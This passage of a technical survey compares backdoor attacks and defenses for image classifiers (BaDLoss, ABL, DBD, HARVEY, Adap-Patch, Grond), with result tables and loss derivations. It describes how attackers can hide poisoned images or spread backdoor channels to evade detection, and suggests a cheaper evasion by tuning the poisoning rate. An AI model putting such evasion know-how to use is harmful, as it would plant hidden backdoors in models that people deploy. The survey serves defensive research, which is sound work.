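The 20% of images removed was large enough to include every poisoned image of every kind, yet the checkerboard backdoor was still largely intact. Many checkerboard images therefore had curves that were less unusual than those of thousands of clean images. This fits the averages, in which the single pixel stood out from the clean images and the checkerboard did not. On GTSRB, where 2% of the images had the checkerboard, removing 10% of the data lowered the checkerboard's ASR to 0.06%.

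The 40% share was chosen on CIFAR-10, so the results there may be somewhat optimistic. But the same settings worked on the full ImageNet dataset with several attacks at once. They reduced the ASR of a patch on 0.1% of the images from 91.20% to 2.45%, while clean accuracy fell from 57.99% to 54.49%.

### Why the 2021 curves look different

The three studies all used small patches on CIFAR-10, but they differed in nearly everything else that could affect learning speed.

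| | Li and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Alex and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-16-1 | PreAct-ResNet18 | ResNet-50 |
| Poisoning rate | 10% in the main comparison | Several | 1% |
| Augmentation while recording losses | No | Yes | No |
| Loss on patch images | Fell much faster than clean loss | Fell more slowly in some runs | Close to clean loss |

The poisoning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues themselves found that the loss on BadNets images fell more slowly at lower rates, and Wu and colleagues found the same for poisoned images in general. The rate can also decide whether isolation works. When Wu and colleagues tested ABL against CL, it isolated only clean images at 5% poisoning but only poisoned ones at 10%. CL stamps only images of the target class, so at 10% it had stamped all of them.

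But the rate can't be the only cause, because the original ABL worked against a BadNets patch at 1% poisoning, while the modified version failed against the checkerboard at the same rate. One possible reason is that the checkerboard is a weaker trigger, since it has only four pixels and its ASR without a defense was lower than the ASR in the 2021 test. The original ABL's loss threshold may also have helped. The optimizers differed too, with Li and colleagues using stochastic gradient descent and Alex and colleagues using AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. None of the studies changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

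The disagreement is older than these experiments. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, proposed a defense that treats low loss as a sign of a clean image. It alternates between two steps:

1. Select a fixed share of the training images, those with the lowest current loss.
2. Update the network using only the selected images.

If the share is 90%, each round on CIFAR-10 trains on 45,000 images and leaves out the 5,000 with the highest loss. This is almost the reverse of ABL. If stamped images had the lowest loss from the start, the method would keep all of them and leave out difficult clean images. But Shen and Sanghavi report that it works against backdoor attacks on image classifiers, which suggests that the stamped images in their tests had relatively high loss when the method selected its images.

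Li and colleagues cite this work for the finding that networks are more accurate on clean images early in training. They point out that it tested only simple BadNets attacks and call for more study of other kinds. But this can't resolve the conflict, because in their experiment BadNets was also one of the attacks whose loss was almost zero after two epochs.

### Poisoned images with ordinary curves

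BaDLoss fails if poisoned images have the same loss curves as clean ones. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to arrange this by training a substitute network, measuring the losses, and adjusting the trigger until the curves match. They consider the attack impractical because each adjustment would require another training run, which would take too much computation, but they did not test it.

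A version of this attack that needs less computation may be possible. Images with the random-noise trigger are learned more slowly than clean images at low poisoning rates and faster at high ones, so at some rate in between, the average losses should be similar. An attacker could look for that rate with a handful of training runs. The match would be imperfect because BaDLoss compares images individually, and two loss curves can have similar averages without being close in every epoch. But images with the checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10 were hard to tell from clean images even without this tuning, and BaDLoss removed them only by discarding 40% of the data.

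Loss curves may also be less useful when the network trains without labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give two altered versions of the same image similar internal features, and to give different images different features. The stamp can't serve as a shortcut to the label "airplane", because the loss doesn't use labels. In the 2024 version of their paper, Alex and colleagues cite a finding by Changjiang Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) that clean and backdoored images have much more similar training dynamics in contrastive learning than in training with labels. They expect BaDLoss to work far less well in contrastive learning.

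## HARVEY (2026): training a deliberately backdoored model to find the poisoned images

A defender can split a training set by looking for either the clean images or the poisoned ones. A model must learn the real task to recognize clean images, and until it does, many difficult clean images look suspicious. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) argue in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that poisoned images are easier to recognize than clean ones because they share one pattern. Their defense, HARVEY, trains a model that learns the backdoor well and little else, then uses it to find the stamped images. It needs no trusted clean images. An extended version of the paper followed in 2026.

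### Low loss as a sign of a clean image

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest example of the opposite approach. Its method, decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD), first trains the network by contrastive learning, which ignores the labels, so a stamped frog's features stay close to those of other frogs. DBD then freezes these features and uses the labels to train only the last layers. The stamped frog looks like a labeling error and has a high loss. DBD keeps the labels of the half of the images with the lowest loss, removes the other labels, and fine-tunes the whole network on all the images.

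DBD treats low-loss images as clean, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) treats them as poisoned. Like DBD, *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao et al., 2023) builds up a pool of clean images, but it updates the split repeatedly during training.

Zhao and Wressnegger describe their reversal as a paradigm shift, though it has several precursors. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) mixes randomly labeled clean images into training, so the model can't learn the real task but still learns the stamp. That method needs a small clean dataset, as *ASSET* (2023) points out. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) strengthens a backdoored model by making it unlearn clean images, and needs no extra clean data. *BaDExpert* (2023) extracts a model of the backdoor from a trained network and uses it to screen inputs.

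### A loss with an upper limit

HARVEY sorts images by reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy compares two lists of probabilities, one from the label and one from the network. The label's list, q, has a 1 for the given class and a 0 for every other class:

cross-entropy = −Σ q_k · ln p_k = −ln p

where p is the probability that the network gives to the training label. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two lists:

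reverse cross-entropy = −Σ p_k · ln q_k

The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so the formula replaces each 0 in q with a tiny number ε. Let C = −ln ε. The given class contributes nothing because ln 1 = 0. Each other class contributes C times its probability, and those probabilities add up to 1 − p. The result is

reverse cross-entropy = C(1 − p)

Zhao and Wressnegger report an ε of 10⁻⁵ and a threshold of C/2 ≈ 4.6052, but ε = 10⁻⁵ gives C = 11.51 and a threshold of 5.76. The reported threshold fits ε = 10⁻⁴, which gives C = 9.21, and the losses in their histograms also end a little above 9. The next table therefore uses C = 9.21.

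| Probability of the training label | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 9.12 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 9.21 |

Suppose the backdoored model assigns a probability above 0.9 to the labels of most stamped images and below 0.01 to the labels of most clean images. The cross-entropy of those clean images could be anywhere from 4.6 upward, with no natural place for a threshold. Their reverse cross-entropy is between 9.12 and 9.21, while that of the stamped images is below 0.92, so a threshold at the midpoint of the scale separates the two groups.

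The error in ε does not affect the split, because C(1 − p) is below C/2 whenever p is above one half, for any value of C. Both losses rank the images in the same order, and a cross-entropy threshold of ln 2 (about 0.69) would select the same images.

This makes one of the paper's tests less informative. When Zhao and Wressnegger replaced reverse cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy, clean accuracy under a BadNets attack fell from 93.34% to 89.85%. But they set the cross-entropy threshold to 5.0, which flags every image with a label probability above 0.7%, and the drop may come entirely from this threshold. The bounded loss is more practical because its midpoint is an obvious threshold, so the defender doesn't have to tune one without knowing which images are poisoned.

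The choice of loss matters more when the network trains on it, as in DBD, which uses symmetric cross-entropy, a weighted sum of cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy. If the network gives an image's label probability p, the gradient on that label's score has size 1 − p for cross-entropy and C · p(1 − p) for reverse cross-entropy, where C is a constant of about 9. For a stamped frog labeled "airplane" with p = 0.01, these are 0.99 and 0.09. The reverse loss therefore does little to make the network fit a label that contradicts the features, so the losses of mislabeled images tend to stay high. Huang and colleagues found that symmetric cross-entropy separated stamped images from clean ones much better than cross-entropy did.

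### From a rough split to a backdoored model

For CIFAR-10 with 5,000 of its 50,000 training images stamped, HARVEY first trains an ordinary network for 20 epochs. It then treats the 25,000 images with the lowest loss as suspects and presumes the other 25,000 are clean. If all the stamped images are among the suspects, that half is 20% poisoned, twice the rate in the whole dataset.

HARVEY then discards that network and starts a new one, the reference model, which it trains for 20 rounds. Each round has four steps:

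1. Train on selected suspects for ten epochs, using local gradient ascent with a loss level of 0.01. In the first round, these are all 25,000 suspects.
2. Unlearn the presumed-clean images for one epoch by raising their loss. This step skips images that the model already gets wrong, and its weight is only 0.01.
3. Calculate the reverse cross-entropy of all 50,000 images. Those below C/2 become the new suspects and the rest are presumed clean.
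4. Select the half of the suspects with the lowest loss for the next round, and add images where needed so that every class keeps at least 1% of its original number.

Suppose one round flags 12,000 images, including all 5,000 stamped ones. If the stamped images have the lowest losses, 83% of the 6,000 images selected for the next round are poisoned before any more are added. The next model learns the stamp from a more heavily poisoned sample and has less opportunity to learn the real task. In a run against Blend, the split stabilized around the tenth round.

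By the end, the reference model is so strongly biased toward the target class, "airplane", that it also has a low loss on clean images of airplanes. Discarding all the suspect images would therefore remove many real airplanes. To avoid this, HARVEY rechecks the suspects with the reference model from the first round, which has learned the stamp but is less biased, and returns those with a high loss to the clean set. When Zhao and Wressnegger used a model from a later round for this step, the final network was less accurate.

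The last stage trains a new network on the clean set for 100 epochs and discards the images still suspected of being poisoned. Only this stage uses image augmentation, so random crops can't remove the patch during detection.

In a ResNet-18 test with a BadNets patch, the discarded set contained all 5,000 stamped images and about 4,000 clean ones. Unlearning helps limit the number of clean images discarded. Without it, clean accuracy was only 86.69%, although the attack success rate (ASR) was still just 1.58%.

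### Results against a BadNets patch

Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with ABL, DBD and two other defenses that need no clean dataset. D-ST, from *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, separates images by how much their features change under transformations such as rotation, because those of stamped images tend to change more. CBD, from *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), deliberately trains a backdoored model, then trains a second model to share as little information with it as possible.

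The stamp was a 2 by 2 colored square on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and a small picture of an apple on Tiny ImageNet. The poisoning rate was 10%. Each cell gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in parentheses, both in percent.

| Dataset and network | No defense | ABL | DBD | D-ST | CBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 100.00 (89.80) | 4.46 (82.72) | 6.61 (70.53) | 99.97 (89.04) | 1.06 (87.95) | 1.50 (89.52) |
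| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100.00 (93.80) | 0.37 (90.67) | 14.65 (93.24) | 0.01 (92.27) | 1.48 (88.19) | 0.56 (93.34) |
| GTSRB, WideResNet-16-1 | 100.00 (96.58) | 0.05 (96.01) | 0.00 (76.81) | 0.00 (95.24) | 1.26 (90.21) | 0.00 (96.96) |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100.00 (98.01) | 0.02 (95.99) | 0.29 (92.68) | 0.00 (95.83) | 0.14 (95.59) | 0.00 (96.90) |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 100.00 (57.03) | 0.00 (46.26) | 100.00 (50.88) | 0.16 (56.10) | 0.27 (49.21) | 0.00 (57.83) |

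ABL and CBD also kept the ASR below 5% in every row, so against a plain patch HARVEY's main advantage is clean accuracy. HARVEY lost at most 1.1 points, while ABL lost up to 10.8 and CBD up to 7.8.

DBD relies on low loss to identify clean images, but on Tiny ImageNet the stamped images had low loss. Of the 10,000 stamped images, 9,955 ended up in the half that DBD treated as credible. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, about 730 of the 5,000 stamped images did. Zhao and Wressnegger had stamped images from every class, so around 500 of the 5,000 were real airplanes with correct labels, which DBD could not detect as labeling errors.

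D-ST found 99.98% of the stamped CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 but only 7.28% with the smaller WideResNet. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the difference to the WideResNet's limited ability to learn the real task. HARVEY found all the stamped images with both networks.

The competing defenses' scores also depend on who ran the tests. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, DBD left an ASR of 14.65% in the HARVEY paper, compared with 0.96% in DBD's original paper and 1.25% in *Training with More Confidence* (2022). For CBD, Zhao and Wressnegger chose the number of initial epochs that gave the highest clean accuracy, which may not be the number that best removes the backdoor.

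### Other attacks, clean data and computing time

The main experiments also included Trojan (here an optimized 3 by 3 corner patch), Blend, WaNet, Dynamic and CL. With HARVEY, the highest ASR across the six attacks was 1.83% on CIFAR-10, 0.87% on GTSRB and 0.48% on Tiny ImageNet. Each of the other defenses left an ASR above 85% in at least one case. In an additional test of HARVEY on VGG11, an older convolutional network, WaNet's ASR was slightly higher, at 2.15%.

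With HARVEY, a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 had an average clean accuracy of 93.56%, compared with 93.73% without a defense. In five tests on clean datasets, HARVEY reduced accuracy by 0.08 to 1.30 points, far less than the drops that later studies found for ABL.

The extra training nearly doubles the computing time. On one graphics card, HARVEY took 0.95 hours for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training, 0.56 for ABL, 0.60 for CBD, 1.76 for D-ST and 19.25 for DBD. On Tiny ImageNet, it took 5.68 hours, compared with 3.19 for ordinary training.

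### A decoy made of copies

An attacker who knows about HARVEY could try to evade it by giving the reference model other images that are easy to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tested this by replacing some of the clean CIFAR-10 images with copies of a single airplane photograph. A network can learn these copies as easily as a stamp, so the attacker hopes the reference model will isolate them and leave the stamped images in the clean set.

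The attack failed whether or not the copied photograph belonged to the target class. With a BadNets patch and "airplane" as the target, the ASR was 0.78% and clean accuracy was 92.34%. With "automobile" as the target, they were 0.28% and 90.32%. The highest ASR for any trigger was 2.57%, for WaNet. Accuracy drops partly because the copies take the place of different clean photographs.

It probably helped that HARVEY has no fixed limit on the number of images it can flag. If a method selects only 500 images, as ABL does, copies could take the places of stamped images, but HARVEY can flag both groups. The test also did not make the stamp harder to learn. An attacker who did that would threaten the first split more directly, and Zhao and Wressnegger did not test this case.

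### When the first split contains little poison

HARVEY needs the first suspect set to contain enough stamped images for the reference model to learn the stamp. The table shows some possible splits of CIFAR-10 into two halves of 25,000 images.

| Stamped images in the dataset | Share in the suspect half | Stamped suspects | Poisoning rate among suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95% | 4,750 | 19% |
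| 500 | 95% | 475 | 1.9% |
| 500 | 50% | 250 | 1% |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 0.2% |

In the third row, the split is no better than random. This could happen with the checkerboard patch from the BaDLoss experiments, because images with that patch had an average loss close to that of clean images. The last row is closer to the case of the single-pixel trigger, which the network learned more slowly. In that row, 450 stamped images are presumed clean, so whenever the reference model starts to label them "airplane", the unlearning step trains it not to.

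HARVEY may still recover from a bad first split. The unlearning is weak, and each round sorts the entire dataset again, so a model that learns the stamp from a few suspects can find the stamped images that the first split missed. If the model never learns the stamp, it will probably spend its 20 rounds learning the easiest clean images, and most of the stamped images will go into the final training set.

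Some evidence suggests that HARVEY can work with few poisoned images. Zhao and Wressnegger report success at poisoning rates below 10%, and their CL attack on Tiny ImageNet stamped only 500 of 100,000 images, or 0.5%. HARVEY found 99% of them, and the ASR was 0%. But those 500 images were the entire target class, and the attacker added noise that made their real content harder to use, so the network was likely to rely on the stamp. A rare corner patch on images from many classes could be much harder to find. If HARVEY caught 90% of 500 such images, 50 would remain, which is enough for some triggers to work.

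## Adap-Patch (2023) and Grond (2025): attacks designed to leave fewer measurable signs

Most of the attacks described so far do nothing to hide the signs that defenses look for. The pruning-aware attack in *Fine-Pruning* is an exception, since it puts the backdoor on channels that clean images also use. Two later attacks hide other signs. Adap-Patch makes stamped images harder to tell from clean ones in the last hidden layer, and Grond makes the backdoor's channels harder to tell from ordinary ones.

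### The cluster that stamped images form

Just before its final layer, a network represents each image as a list of features. In a ResNet-20, the list has 64 numbers, which define a point in 64-dimensional space. In an ordinary backdoored network, the points for training images labeled "airplane" form two clusters, one of real airplanes and one of stamped images. Researchers call this latent separability.

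*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons why stamped and clean images form separate clusters. The network has to override a stamped frog's real features to output "airplane", so it may learn a signal for the stamp that outweighs everything else in the image. It may also learn the stamp as a shortcut that uses none of the real task's features, in which case nothing draws the two clusters together.

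The defense Spectral Signatures finds the direction along which a class's points vary most, scores each image by its squared distance from the class average in that direction, and removes the images with the highest scores. Suppose the feature that varies most is 0 on 5,000 real airplanes and 10 on 150 stamped images. The average is 0.29, so each stamped image scores about 94 and each airplane about 0.08. Activation Clustering splits each class's points into two groups and treats an unusually small group as poisoned. With either defense, the defender then retrains the network on the remaining images.

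The silhouette score measures how separate the clusters are. For each image, a is the average distance to the other images in its own group and b is the average distance to the images in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An image with a = 4 and b = 7.5 scores 0.47. If b falls to 4.4, the score falls to 0.09. These scores happen to be close to the averages Qi and colleagues measured for BadNets (0.47) and Adap-Patch (0.09).

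### How far Adap-Patch reduces the separation

The Adap-Patch attacker only needs to supply training data. The stamps are weaker and more varied in training than at test time. Because some stamped training images keep their correct labels, the stamp alone no longer predicts the label, and the network has to combine it with other features of the image.

Qi and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabeled images, or 0.3% of the training set. SCAn and SPECTRE in the table are newer defenses that also look for clusters.

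| Defense | Poisoned images removed, BadNets (%) | Poisoned images removed, Adap-Patch (%) | ASR after retraining, BadNets (%) | ASR after retraining, Adap-Patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.9 | 97.5 |
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 93.1 |
| Activation Clustering | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 97.5 |
| SCAn | 99.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 94.8 |

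The attack lowered attack success rate (ASR) by only 2.4 points and did not reduce clean accuracy. The comparison with BadNets isn't quite fair because Adap-Patch uses different stamps, so Qi and colleagues also tested the Adap-Patch stamps without the correctly labeled images. SPECTRE then removed 94.7% of the poisoned images and Spectral Signatures removed 62.7%, while Activation Clustering still removed none. Varied stamps were therefore enough to defeat Activation Clustering, but defeating the other defenses also required the correctly labeled images.

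The separation shrinks but does not disappear. A linear classifier given the true labels can still partly separate the two groups, and the attack becomes much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabeled images. The attack also did worse on GTSRB, where its ASR was 63.1% and Spectral Signatures removed 74.4% of the poisoned images, and with a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where the figures were 63.6% and 53.3%.

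Later measurements differ on how much Adap-Patch's stealth lowers its ASR. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 at 0.3% poisoning, but below 3% on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette. A BadNets patch at the same rate reached at least 86.7% on all four datasets. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% reduced the Adap-Patch ASR on CIFAR-10 to 30.1%, perhaps because the number of correctly labeled stamped images rises too. But *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu, Koffas and Picek, 2025) reports 100% on CIFAR-10 at every rate from 0.3% to 5%. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the gap probably comes from the implementation or training settings.

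### Loss, pruning and other defenses against Adap-Patch

Qi and colleagues tested the isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning, though they did not plot loss curves. Of the 500 images with the lowest loss, 21 (4.2%) were poisoned under BadNets and none were under Adap-Patch. A random selection of 500 would contain one or two poisoned images. Low loss was thus only a weak sign of the BadNets patch when it was this rare, and it did not help identify images poisoned by Adap-Patch.

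Adap-Patch images may still have different loss curves from clean ones. The correctly labeled stamped images contradict the mislabeled ones, so the mislabeled images may look like labeling errors and keep an unusually high loss. A defense such as BaDLoss, which looks for any unusual curve, might find them.

The pruning evidence is also weak. After fine-pruning, the ASR was 99.5% for Adap-Patch but also 88.9% for BadNets, and clean accuracy fell to about 81% for both. The ResNet-20 has only 64 channels in its last convolutional layer, the same number as the WideResNet in which fine-pruning failed against a plain patch. Adap-Patch may therefore have contributed little to the failure.

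Several defenses that don't rely on clusters still worked. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it, reduced the ASR to 2.2%, almost the same as for BadNets (1.7%). Neural attention distillation reduced it to 19.5%. STRIP, which blends a test image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable, caught 99.9% of stamped test images while flagging 10% of clean ones. An attacker can use a different test stamp to evade STRIP more often, but one such stamp that lowered detection to 70% also lowered the ASR to 86.5%.

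Xu, Koffas and colleagues also tried the method from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, which mixes randomly labeled clean images into training. The method found every BadNets image at all five poisoning rates. Against Adap-Patch, it found 494 of 500 poisoned images at a rate of 1%, but only 86 of 150 at 0.3%, where it also flagged 3,825 clean images.

Cluster-based detection may still be possible with a better measure. Zhang, Bai and colleagues argue in *BARBIE* that adaptive attacks can easily defeat clustering and simple distances, and propose a different measure of latent separability that should withstand such attacks.

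### Common attacks against 17 defenses

Adap-Patch hides poisoned images, whereas Grond is designed to reduce the signs of a backdoor in the trained network. Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defenses to see whether the attacks leave such signs. Nine of the defenses repair a network by pruning or fine-tuning, seven detect backdoored models or stamped inputs, and one screens the training data. On CIFAR-10, every attack was substantially weakened by at least one of the nine repair methods. Narcissus, which uses an optimized trigger over the whole image, was the most resistant, but its attack success rate still fell to 23.98%.

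Xu, Koffas and colleagues explain this with trigger-activated change (TAC), the average change in a channel's output when the trigger appears. In plots of 512 channels in a ResNet-18, the common attacks produced a few channels with a far higher TAC than the rest. They then pruned channels in order of TAC and, for all ten attacks tested, found a threshold that gave a low ASR and kept clean accuracy high. The pruning test supports the claim about few channels more strongly than the plots do, because it removes the channels that react most.

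In Grond, the attacker trains the network with an invisible trigger and repeatedly adjusts channels that begin to stand out. The attacker must control training, so a victim would receive the finished model. The next table compares Grond with a 3 by 3 BadNets patch on a ResNet-18, with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Each cell gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in parentheses, both in percent.

| Defense | BadNets | Grond |
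|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (93.13) | 98.04 (93.43) |
| Fine-Pruning | 71.71 (92.42) | 99.73 (93.09) |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.06 (91.60) | 94.01 (91.43) |
| Channel Lipschitzness Pruning | 49.02 (88.99) | 87.89 (93.29) |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 13.82 (84.04) | 85.22 (91.83) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.96 (91.07) | 94.28 (91.75) |
| FT-SAM | 2.84 (92.01) | 80.07 (92.02) |

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) disabled the BadNets patch just by deleting channels. The other three pruning methods left between 14% and 72% of the attack in place. A backdoor can therefore depend on channels that are safe to delete, even when most methods miss some of them.

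The BadNets figures also depend on the training setup. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 that had been backdoored with a BadNets patch at 5% poisoning and measured an ASR of 37%, close to the 43.96% here. In BackdoorBench's standard setup, with a different ResNet and 10% poisoning, the ASR after fine-tuning was only 1.5%.

### How FT-SAM shrinks large weights

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, which introduced FT-SAM, explains why ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so those images produce small gradients and fine-tuning barely changes the weights. In a network with the Blend trigger, the channels with the highest TAC received no larger gradients than the others, and fine-tuning lowered the ASR only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

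FT-SAM makes each training step harder for the network:

1. Find a small change to the weights that raises the loss on clean images as much as possible.
2. Calculate the gradient at these changed weights.
3. Return to the original weights and use that gradient to update them.

The method allows larger changes to larger weights. If w is a weight, g is its gradient and ρ sets the overall size of the disturbance, the change is

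change = ρ · w² · g / √(sum of (w · g)² over all weights)

Suppose two weights are 4 and 1, each has a gradient of 0.1, and ρ is 0.5. The larger weight changes by 1.94 and the smaller one by 0.12, so a weight four times as large changes 16 times as much. Keeping the loss low under these changes favors solutions that don't depend on a few large weights.

This should help against backdoors because, across ten attacks, channels with larger weights tended to have a higher TAC. FT-SAM shrank the large weights most and lowered the Blend ASR to 4.91%. It also lowered the ASR of a BadNets patch from 93.79% to 1.63%, but that result is less informative because ordinary fine-tuning reached 1.70%. The patch in the Grond study is a better test because its ASR was 43.96% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.84% after FT-SAM.

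### Is Grond's backdoor spread out?

Grond's TAC plot shows no comparable group of outlying channels. When Xu, Koffas and colleagues pruned its channels in order of TAC, clean accuracy fell as well, so they conclude that the backdoor is spread over many channels. The pruning test alone can't establish this, because clean accuracy would also fall if a few channels served both the backdoor and the real task, as in the pruning-aware attack. The lack of outliers in the TAC plot is better evidence that the backdoor is spread over many channels.

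The adjustments during training seem to matter more than the trigger in at least one case. FT-SAM reduced the same invisible trigger's ASR to 2.37% in an InceptionNeXt, a newer convolutional network, trained without the adjustments, but the ASR after FT-SAM was 92.02% when they were used. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) left an ASR of 96.57% in this network even without the adjustments, so its failure with them is little evidence of their effect.

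The trigger also helps because it is optimized to resemble features of the target class. Random noise of the same strength had an ASR of only 1.28% before any defense. Because of this resemblance, a network might respond to the trigger without having learned a backdoor. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small optimized changes to images, should reduce such a response. It raised a Grond network's accuracy on adversarial images from 3.82% to 62.24% but left the ASR at 89.69%, so much of the response to the trigger is probably learned.

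Xu, Koffas and colleagues also tried to achieve the same effect with poisoned data alone. Their best version reached an ASR of 90.78%, but CLP cut it to 5.84%. Their evidence for a hidden backdoor therefore applies only to attackers who control training.

Grond also has weaknesses. On a DenseNet121, FT-SAM reduced its ASR to 16.91% or 23.88%, depending on which network the attacker had used to create the trigger. On a small InceptionNeXt, FT-SAM left one version of the trigger with an ASR of only 2.17%. The method that trains on randomly labeled images found 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 208 of 500 at 1%. That method needs the poisoned training set, which a user who downloads a Grond model wouldn't normally have.

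Xu, Koffas and colleagues adapted the method to vision transformers by adjusting attention heads instead of channels. FT-SAM reduced the ASR on a ViT-Base trained on CIFAR-10 from 98.80% to 98.10%. There is no matching test of an ordinary patch, so it is unclear how much of this resistance comes from adjusting the heads.

### Does it work for visible patches?

Xu, Koffas and colleagues combined Grond's injection method with other attacks and tested them against ANP. ASR after pruning rose for every attack. The gains were large for BadNets, Blend and three others, but small for WaNet and two attacks with similarly subtle triggers, possibly because a faint change to the image only works if it produces a strong internal response. This is good evidence that an attacker can hide a BadNets patch's trigger channels from ANP. The evidence doesn't extend to FT-SAM, which had nearly eliminated the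 ordinary patch.

A separate test did use FT-SAM. Its visible trigger was a picture of a car, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and pasted onto the training images. The trigger covered about seven times the area of a 3 by 3 patch. The researchers tried four combinations of labels and target class.

| Labels of stamped images | Target class | ASR before defense (%) | ASR after CLP (%) | ASR after FT-SAM (%) |
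|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to target | Airplane | 100 | 100 | 7.39 |
| Changed to target | Automobile | 100 | 100 | 12.17 |
| Correct | Airplane | 94.42 | 93.50 | 31.37 |
| Correct | Automobile | 74.64 | 70.66 | 9.38 |

CLP had almost no effect, but FT-SAM removed most of each backdoor. Grond's resistance to FT-SAM therefore doesn't carry over to this patch. Its resistance to CLP may carry over, but the researchers would have had to test the same picture without the injection method to confirm that, because CLP had left almost half of the plain BadNets attack in place.

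### A second set of measurements in 2026

The survey *SoK*, citing the Grond paper, describes Grond as stealthy in the image and in the network's features and weights. Tajalli and colleagues tested this claim across ten attacks and four datasets. Adap-Patch had the smallest overall footprint in the features and Grond had the smallest in the weights, but no attack had the smallest in all three places.

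The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. The weight score is the highest value of CLP's channel measure, and was 6.09 in a clean network.

| Attack | ASR (%) | Silhouette | Highest TAC | Highest weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 0.507 | 3.90 | 6.59 |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1 | 0.254 | 6.44 | 10.7 |
| Grond | 92.9 | 0.435 | 2.43 | 3.60 |

Grond's silhouette is close to that of BadNets, so its stamped images still form a fairly distinct cluster at this rate. Adap-Patch's stamped images form a less distinct cluster, but a poorly learned backdoor could also cause that. Its result at 0.3% poisoning is more convincing, because its silhouette was 0.050, compared with 0.355 for BadNets, even though its ASR was 92.2%. Adap-Patch's TAC and weight score were both higher than those of BadNets in this comparison, so its backdoor channels are not hidden.

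The BadNets weight score is only slightly above the clean network's, which may help explain why CLP works poorly against some patch backdoors. Single values are uncertain, however, because both channel measures varied by about 17% when Tajalli and colleagues retrained the networks with new random seeds.

A faint trigger can also have a low TAC because it changes the image less. To correct for this, Tajalli and colleagues divide each channel's TAC by its value in a clean network and multiply the result by the channel's weight score. The average over the last convolutional layer is 16.2 for BadNets, 8.4 for Adap-Patch and 1.9 for Grond. Grond's faint trigger therefore doesn't fully explain its low TAC. But the average doesn't show how many channels carry the backdoor. For example, DFBA, an attack that writes its backdoor into a single channel per layer, scores 10.2, less than BadNets.

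The final table lists a defense that still worked against each attack on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Access needed | Signature reduced | Defense that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | Training data | Separate cluster in the last hidden layer | Neural Cleanse (ASR 2.2%) |
| Grond | Control of training | A few channels with high TAC | FT-SAM on a DenseNet121 (ASR 16.91% or 23.88%), but not on a ResNet-18 |
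| Visible 8 by 8 picture with Grond's injection method | Control of training | Possibly the large channel weights that CLP looks for | FT-SAM (ASR 7.39% to 31.37%) |
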